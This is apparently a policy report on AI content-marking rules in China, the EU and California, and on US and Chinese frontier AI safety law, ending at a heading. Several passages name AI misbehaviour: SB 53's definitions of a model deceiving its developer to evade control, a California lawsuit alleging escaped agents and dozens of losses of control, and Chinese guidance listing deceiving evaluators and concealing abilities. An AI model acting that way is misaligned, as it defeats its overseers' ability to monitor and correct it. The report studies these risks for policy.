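The developers ran most of these tests, and thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of writing quality. Still, a serious loss of quality would probably have shown up in Google's ratings. There is stronger evidence that watermarks are easy to weaken than that they make text worse.

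### From a pledge to three sets of rules

China required providers to mark AI-generated content before American companies promised to do so. From January 2023, the rules that made providers confirm users' identities also required them to mark what their services generated and to label it conspicuously if it might confuse the public. The American companies' White House pledge on marking, made in July 2023, did not cover text. According to Wang and colleagues, the pledge also included tools for checking whether a company's own systems had generated a piece of content.

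Three sets of rules now contain detailed duties.

| Rules | Who is bound | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Providers of generative services | Add visible or audible labels, and metadata that identifies the provider | 1 September 2025 |
| | Platforms | Check the metadata and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected | 1 September 2025 |
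| | Users | Declare AI-generated content when posting it | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems | Make audio, images, video and text detectable as AI output by machines | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| | Organisations using the systems | Disclose deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
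| | Large online platforms | Preserve provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
| | Makers of cameras and recorders | Offer buyers the option of marking what they record | 1 January 2028 |

China's measures go furthest because they bind the developer, the platform and the person posting. They also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, forge or hide the labels. A provider may give a user an unlabelled copy on request, but it must make the user responsible for labelling and keep a record for at least six months.

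California's law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, does not cover text. It was due to apply from January 2026, but legislators postponed it to August and added duties for platforms and device makers.

In the EU, an organisation must disclose that text is AI-generated only if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it does not have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. People using AI privately do not have to label what they produce.

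The EU's 2026 omnibus law postponed several parts of the AI Act but changed the marking dates less than the others. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the marking duty was due to begin. New systems still had to comply from 2 August, but systems already on the market, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, had until 2 December 2026. Both old and new systems must now mark their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gave a maximum fine equal to the one for breaches of the general-purpose model duties.

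### What the marking code requires

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The EU again relied on a voluntary code for the details, and published it on 10 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). This code is separate from the general-purpose AI code of 2025.

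IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, concluded that no existing technique met all four of the Act's requirements. To address this, the code generally requires signatories to put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, audio and video. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC thinks it is the only technology that fits the description of signed metadata. For text, signatories must use a watermark unless the passage is very short. Keeping a log of outputs can help but, according to the law firm PLMJ, is not enough on its own.

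Signatories must also avoid removing marks from material that users put into their systems, and must forbid users to remove them. They must provide a free way to detect their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's tool in turn.

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) list of signatories to the section for providers contained 103 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not listed. Meta had refused to sign the general-purpose code a year earlier. Companies that do not sign must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

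### What the nine developers mark

| Developer | Images and files | Audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SynthID on most | SynthID on most | SynthID on most |
| OpenAI | C2PA since 2024, SynthID since May 2026 | SynthID on supported audio since July 2026; C2PA on Sora videos | textGrain, in the EU first, from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | C2PA on supported files | Not a main product | SynthID-type watermark |
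| Meta | Visible labels, watermark and metadata | Unclear | Has signed the EU code |
| Mistral | Has signed the EU code | Has signed the EU code | Has signed the EU code |
| xAI | Little public evidence beyond a visible logo | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Bound by Chinese rules | Bound by Chinese rules | Announced labels in September 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Bound by Chinese rules | Bound by Chinese rules | Bound by Chinese rules |

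Only the first three rows contain much evidence of working marks across several kinds of content, and the rest mostly list promises and legal duties. Information Age, the source for Google's entry, reported that Google marks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

Coverage is incomplete even among the leading companies. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, but it warns that text from several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI chose to start with ChatGPT users in the EU and to let API customers elsewhere opt in.

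Most readers cannot yet check text for watermarks. Anthropic limits its detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organisations. These limits are reasonable because anyone trying to evade a public detector could keep editing a passage until its score dropped. However, they also make the detectors of little use to a teacher or voter who wants to know where a text came from.

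### Marks that vanish after posting

Platforms have been a weak link in labelling. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video carrying C2PA credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it put that notice in the description, where few people look. One video is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test showed that viewers may not learn of a file's credentials even when the developer has signed it correctly.

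Platforms may have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. Walter Pasquarelli, a Cambridge researcher cited in Uuk's summary of a Politico report, pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. California addresses this problem with a duty on platforms that starts in January 2027. The EU's marking duty falls on AI providers, so its effect depends partly on whether platforms use the marks.

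China has acted against accounts as well as companies. In early 2026 its internet regulator announced action against more than 13,000 accounts in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content. This is evidence that the regulator is willing to enforce the rules, but it doesn't show what share of unlabelled content escapes enforcement.

European enforcement has barely begun, and some national authorities are still deciding who will do it. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator is assigned to check marks only until 31 December 2026. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026) reported that the instructions for the agency replacing it do not mention supervision under the AI Act. This may matter less for the largest developers, since the omnibus law also gave the AI Office supervision of some systems that model developers provide themselves.

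### Why the law did not wait

Legislators were worried about deepfakes before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already included a duty to disclose them. Elections made the issue more urgent. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, and the following month 20 technology companies promised in Munich to work on detecting and labelling deceptive election material. California enacted its law less than two months before the presidential election. The robocall did not prompt the EU's rule, which negotiators had agreed in December 2023.

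The rule was also easy to write, because a legislator can require a company to mark its output without deciding how dangerous a model is or when the company should withhold it. The public can easily understand its purpose. C2PA gave the drafters an existing industry standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other large companies already backed. Anthropic says its watermark produces no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, so the expense is small.

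For text, competition was a bigger obstacle than cost. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had a working text watermark and detector for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less. If only one company marked its text, it risked losing those users to a rival that didn't. OpenAI did not begin marking text until October 2026, and both it and Anthropic gave the AI Act as the reason. Google and OpenAI, however, were marking images before any EU or American requirement applied.

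### Whether partial marking helps

Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people could remove, forge or degrade these signals with relatively simple processing. Forgery may be the more serious problem because it can discredit genuine evidence. Someone could use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a real photograph, then cite the resulting mark as proof that the scene never happened. The detector would correctly detect that an AI tool had processed the picture, but the public would draw the wrong conclusion.

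Honest users may face a milder version of this. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office using Claude to tidy, translate or format a human-written release could add an AI watermark to it. A translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, but a light proofread usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected.

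Users of open models can avoid watermarks and labels much as they can avoid classifiers. They could disable the watermark in the original release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a line of code. DeepSeek's labels likewise apply only on its own service. Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A watermark would not help those victims anyway, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

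Supporters reply that most people don't try to evade marking. They post what the popular tools give them, and automatic labels could cover far more of those posts than human fact-checkers can. Signed metadata also lets a news agency prove where its photographs came from, which will become more useful as fakes improve.

This seems right, provided people do not treat unmarked content as genuine. Suppose AI made 20% of the images on a platform and 60% of those carry a readable mark. An unmarked image would still have about a 9% chance of being AI-made. That is an improvement on 20%, but those AI-made images would include most of the ones meant to deceive. Marking is therefore a reasonable way to inform the public about ordinary AI content but a poor defence against a determined forger. Informing the public is a good argument for a legal duty to mark AI content, and stopping forgers is a weak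 one, although deepfakes and elections did much to win support for the duty.

### The dates

Months run from the White House pledge of July 2023.

| Milestone | United States and EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | August 2023, SynthID for images (1) | No clear date |
| Joint pledge | July 2023, White House (0) | None comparable |
| Official code | 10 June 2026, EU marking code (35) | None; binding rules came first |
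| Law enacted | June 2024, AI Act (11) | November 2022 (8 months earlier) |
| Duty in force | 2 August 2026, EU and California (36) | 10 January 2023 (6 months earlier); detailed measures on 1 September 2025 (25) |

Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in using some form of marking in August 2026, 37 months after the pledge, so a majority of the nine developers had it by then at the latest. If Alibaba or Z.ai complied with China's measures from the first day, a majority had it by September 2025. The starting point is also debatable, because OpenAI had put a small coloured strip on DALL·E 2 images in 2022, though anyone could crop it out.

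## How US policy turned voluntary safeguards into law

To require safeguards against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, legislators had to judge how dangerous a model was, which they did not have to do when requiring marks on AI content. American governments took two years to agree on an answer that a legislature would pass and a governor would sign.

### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

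The federal government moved first. On 30 October 2023, three months after the White House commitments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) prints the full text. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very capable models. The reports had to cover:

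- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. On its face, this interim rule did not require companies to run those tests, so a company could reduce what it had to report by testing less.

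Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's later threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

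Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that he had overreached because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. No court ruled on the question, but the objection is weaker against the reporting duty than it would be against an order to make or withhold something, since Commerce has long used the Act to survey industries.

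The order produced some results. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. That July NIST published a risk profile for generative AI and draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. In September Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government does not appear to have published the companies' reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acted on them.

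The threshold outlived the order. CSIS found that most state bills on frontier AI took their definition of a covered model from it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which went much further than Biden's order. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down completely, and protect whistleblowers, including contractors.

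The shutdown duty, or "kill switch", drew some of the strongest opposition. Critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Open-source developers feared being held responsible for copies they could not control. Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

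Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom's objection to the size threshold is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. It uses the same threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. Newsom's choice makes more sense as a judgment about burdens, since SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

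### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published that June, recommended "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state would let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose enough for others to check them. The report cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as warnings, because companies there had known more about the harm from their products than the public did. It favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party testing.

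*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench bad rules if they legislate early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 tries to avoid this by making companies produce evidence that later laws could be based on. The report is sympathetic to the law, and several contributors have since taken jobs with a stake in it, at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

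SB 53 followed most of the experts' advice. California Legislature records list three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. But legislators also made concessions, dropping the planned audits and a provision letting the attorney general make rules. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes for the legislature to make. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

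### What SB 53 requires

California's AI frontier model disclosure law, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

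The law relies on a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

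Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, protect weights, respond to incidents and handle the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

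A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents almost as narrowly as catastrophic risk. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

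The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Companies may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The rules do not cover contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, a penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

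### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53. The original bill prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed both provisions and adopted California's thresholds. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

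| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Key start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for audits |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
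| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Outside checks | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for a missed audit |

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once one large state had a law that most companies could accept, legislators elsewhere had a tested text to copy and a reason not to ask for more. New York's retreat fits this explanation well. Illinois copied much of the text too, but added the audit requirement that California had dropped.

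### Which provisions survived

CSIS compared six state bills with other frameworks and concluded that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the heaviest failed. This conclusion fits the bills, but the sample is small. Three had become law by July 2026, SB 1047 had failed, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending when CSIS finished its comparison. Individual provisions are a better test because legislators kept some and dropped others as the bills moved through the legislature.

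| Provision | What companies had done or promised | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | All five American developers in the nine-developer set had one by December 2025 | Required it in all three states |
| Protection of weights | 11 of the 12 frameworks METR compared covered it | Included it in all three laws |
| Incident reports to government | No general practice | Required them in all three states |
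| Whistleblower protection | Not in the Seoul commitments | Kept it in California and Illinois, dropped it in New York |
| Annual outside audit | No clear case among the nine | Kept it in Illinois, dropped it in California and New York |
| Withholding a model that is too dangerous | Promised at Seoul; 9 of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting deployment | Passed it in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed; dropped it in New York |
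| Full shutdown | No joint promise | Passed it in SB 1047; left it out of the later bills |

The first two rows and the last support CSIS's view, but the others fit less well. Companies did not generally report incidents to governments, yet a duty to do so passed everywhere. The companies at Seoul had promised to withhold a model whose risks they could not contain, but a duty to do so failed in both states that tried it.

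A better predictor is who makes the final decision about a model. Frameworks, reports and whistleblower channels leave the company free to decide whether to release it. A legal ban on unreasonable risk would let an attorney general or a judge overrule that decision. Companies were willing to promise restraint as long as they decided when it applied. Even the Illinois audit, the heaviest duty to become law, checks a company's compliance without letting the auditor block a model's release.

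### Two ways to read the result

One reading is that the law spreads good practice. The leading companies worked out how to manage a new kind of risk, and legislators then required the same of every company large enough to matter. The law can also prevent backsliding. Releasing a model more than a month before publishing its model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would violate SB 53.

The other reading is that the law records what the companies had already chosen to do. The American developers in the set of nine already had frameworks, so SB 53 brought in few newcomers. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates, cited by CSIS, put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ operations. That is probably an undercount, since companies rarely disclose the figure and Anthropic, which has no model on the list, has written a framework to comply with the law. But the group of covered companies is small on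 any count, and its members helped shape the rules. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating theirs. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several sets of rules at once.

The second reading explains the text of the laws better. Evidence that these practices reduce harm was still limited when the laws passed, so calling them "proven" would also be generous. SB 53's supporters defend it partly as a way to gather that evidence. But the second reading understates the duties that companies had not already adopted voluntarily, especially incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also makes the companies' influence sound more sinister than necessary. Legislators who want workable rules have to consult the few companies that know how the work is done, though they do not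 have to accept the answers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal law should go further than SB 53. Under SB 53, a company that faithfully follows a weak framework still complies with the law's framework requirement. The advocacy group preferred New York's original bill, which would have required protections to be reasonable as well as published, giving the state recourse against a company whose policy was inadequate. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards.

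### Attempts to stop the states

The Trump administration regarded state AI laws as an obstacle to competing with China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened some federal funding. Section 6 directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it would be an obvious target. But an executive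 order cannot normally override state law alone, and Congress probably never gave a communications regulator this power over AI developers. SB 53 stayed in force through 2026.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law to pre-empt "cumbersome" state ones. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. CSIS reports that its section on frontier models follows the pattern of the state laws, but would add independent verification organisations like those in recent Virginia and Connecticut laws and block state laws on AI development for three years. A stricter Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Any bill not passed before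 this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Pre-emption would change the effect of rules like California's even if Congress copied them exactly. As a state law, SB 53 sets a minimum, and Illinois could build on it. A federal version that blocked state laws would also set a maximum. Companies would benefit from a single set of rules, but states would lose the freedom that led to the audit requirement.

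### Access before release, by invitation

The US government's interest in testing revived in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities and a voluntary scheme for sharing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered".

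Under the scheme, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can also help choose those partners. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline asked for 90 days' access, but the administration dropped it after industry complaints. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

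Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. This showed that the reassurance did little to limit the government's other powers, since a company could decline the voluntary scheme and still need a licence.

Biden's order required companies to report what they had found about several kinds of danger. Under Trump's order, the government invites companies to hand over the model itself, which gives testers far more to work with, but participation is voluntary and the testing covers only cyberattacks.

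The federal government turned to pledges again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no one can enforce it in court. It provides for more outside scrutiny than the July 2023 pledges did, but federal policy on frontier safety again relied on voluntary commitments, as it had three years earlier.

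### California goes to court

California's first major case over the safety of frontier AI development is not based on its frontier AI law. On 29 September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of his investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office said that the company had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

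California claimed that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state cites 80 or more losses of control, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

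OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major developer had found. He also cited OpenAI's published investigations and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

SB 53's narrow definitions may explain why Bonta chose older laws. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries and arose from a test of cyberattack ability, so it may not have qualified as a critical safety incident. If so, a developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of those incidents to the state. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Judging by this case, that may require amending the law.

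Private groups cannot enforce SB 53. On 12 November, four such groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as Bonta's first claim. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want to halt further development, which SB 53 could not require.

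### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

Voluntary safety policies always had some legal force, because a company that lied about its safeguards could face a claim for deceptive business practices. The state would have to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people. Bonta is now trying to show this, and is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

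SB 53 gives the state a more direct claim, because a large developer that does not follow its published framework violates the law even if nobody was deceived or hurt. The maximum penalty is also 400 times higher. If a company promised in its framework to test a model for biological risks before release and then skipped the test, the attorney general would need only the framework and evidence of the omission. Before 2026, the same company might have faced bad publicity and a complaint from a watchdog.

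The company can still change the promise, but it must do so publicly and give reasons. It also cannot make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who report that the company is breaking its framework have some protection. If someone is harmed, a lawyer suing for negligence can show the jury the precautions the company itself described as appropriate.

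The weakness is that the company writes the rule that binds it. The dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex arose in February 2026, after the duty took effect, but no public enforcement action under SB 53 is known to have followed. A court deciding such a case would interpret the company's policy much as it interprets a contract, except that the public had no part in negotiating the terms.

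## Uptake by Chinese developers

China had binding rules for chatbots before any company there published a safety framework. In August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, China started requiring developers to pass tests before offering a model to the public. These tests cover harms other than weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On those risks, Chinese developers have promised nearly as much as American ones but published far less.

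### The tests a public model must pass

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, oversees the basic rules, known as the Interim Measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, describes the requirements. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

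A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets out the procedure. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and has two steps:

1. The company assembles documents showing that its training data comply with the rules, that it followed the rules for labelling the data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the model in use.
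2. The company tests the model against 31 risks, which concern forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and unreliable service.

A model could pass the registration procedure without anyone checking whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. However, a February 2024 draft told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues cite this draft as a precedent for adding tests of dangerous abilities to the procedure. They also want regulators to require a safety framework for registration.

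### Two sets of promises

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories at Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.ai signed on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris (MLex, 2025). By signing, all three companies promised to publish a safety framework. None had published one when Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, and there is no clear sign that any has since.

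Most of China's other large developers signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced its AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Singer counted 16 of them as making such promises for the first time, so the other was presumably Zhipu. By the end of 2024, all nine developers in the set had signed the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones or both.

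The Chinese and Seoul commitments have much in common and share some identical phrases. The Chinese signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming, and to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. Their commitments are more detailed than Seoul's on protecting data and infrastructure, and one covers precautions for open-source releases.

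However, the Chinese text has no equivalent of Seoul's central promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and withhold any model that could not be kept below them. A company can therefore keep the Chinese promise by testing its models without stating what result would stop a release. Singer suggests that Seoul's limits might have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI after a crackdown on technology companies.

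The AIIA's official backing could matter more than the wording of the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, led earlier AIIA work that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer thought the new commitments might also foreshadow regulation, but two years later no binding Chinese rule requires companies to test for severe risks.

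In July 2025 a related body issued an updated version of the commitments, which five more companies signed. It called on them to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That November CAICT published a safety report that, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, contained its first full results from security tests of coding models. CAICT tested 15 models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT has since invited companies to register for a 2026 round of assessments. Nobody appears to have published an account of which signatories have kept which promises.

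### Red lines and state guidance

In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. It is the nearest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework and covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, in which people can no longer steer a model or shut it down.

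The framework has two kinds of threshold. As a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Developers would look for signs of this with question sets such as LAB-Bench, which Anthropic has also used. Before training a model, they are supposed to predict its abilities from how earlier models improved with size.

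The laboratory has applied its own framework in a series of technical reports, the most recent of which is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). But no company has to follow the framework, and question sets have the same weakness here as in Anthropic's case.

The state's main document on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, and China's computer emergency team published in 2024 and updated to version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its principles and recognised that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it dealt much more thoroughly with open-source models than the first version had. Version 2.0 grades risks by how people use an AI system, at what scale, and how intelligent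 the system is. It is not binding and, unlike the Shanghai framework, does not specify a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves, because people might become unable to predict or control the technology's pace and direction. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, version 3.0 also lists deceiving evaluators and concealing abilities as risks, but still sets no mandatory requirements based on a model's capability.

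### What the companies publish

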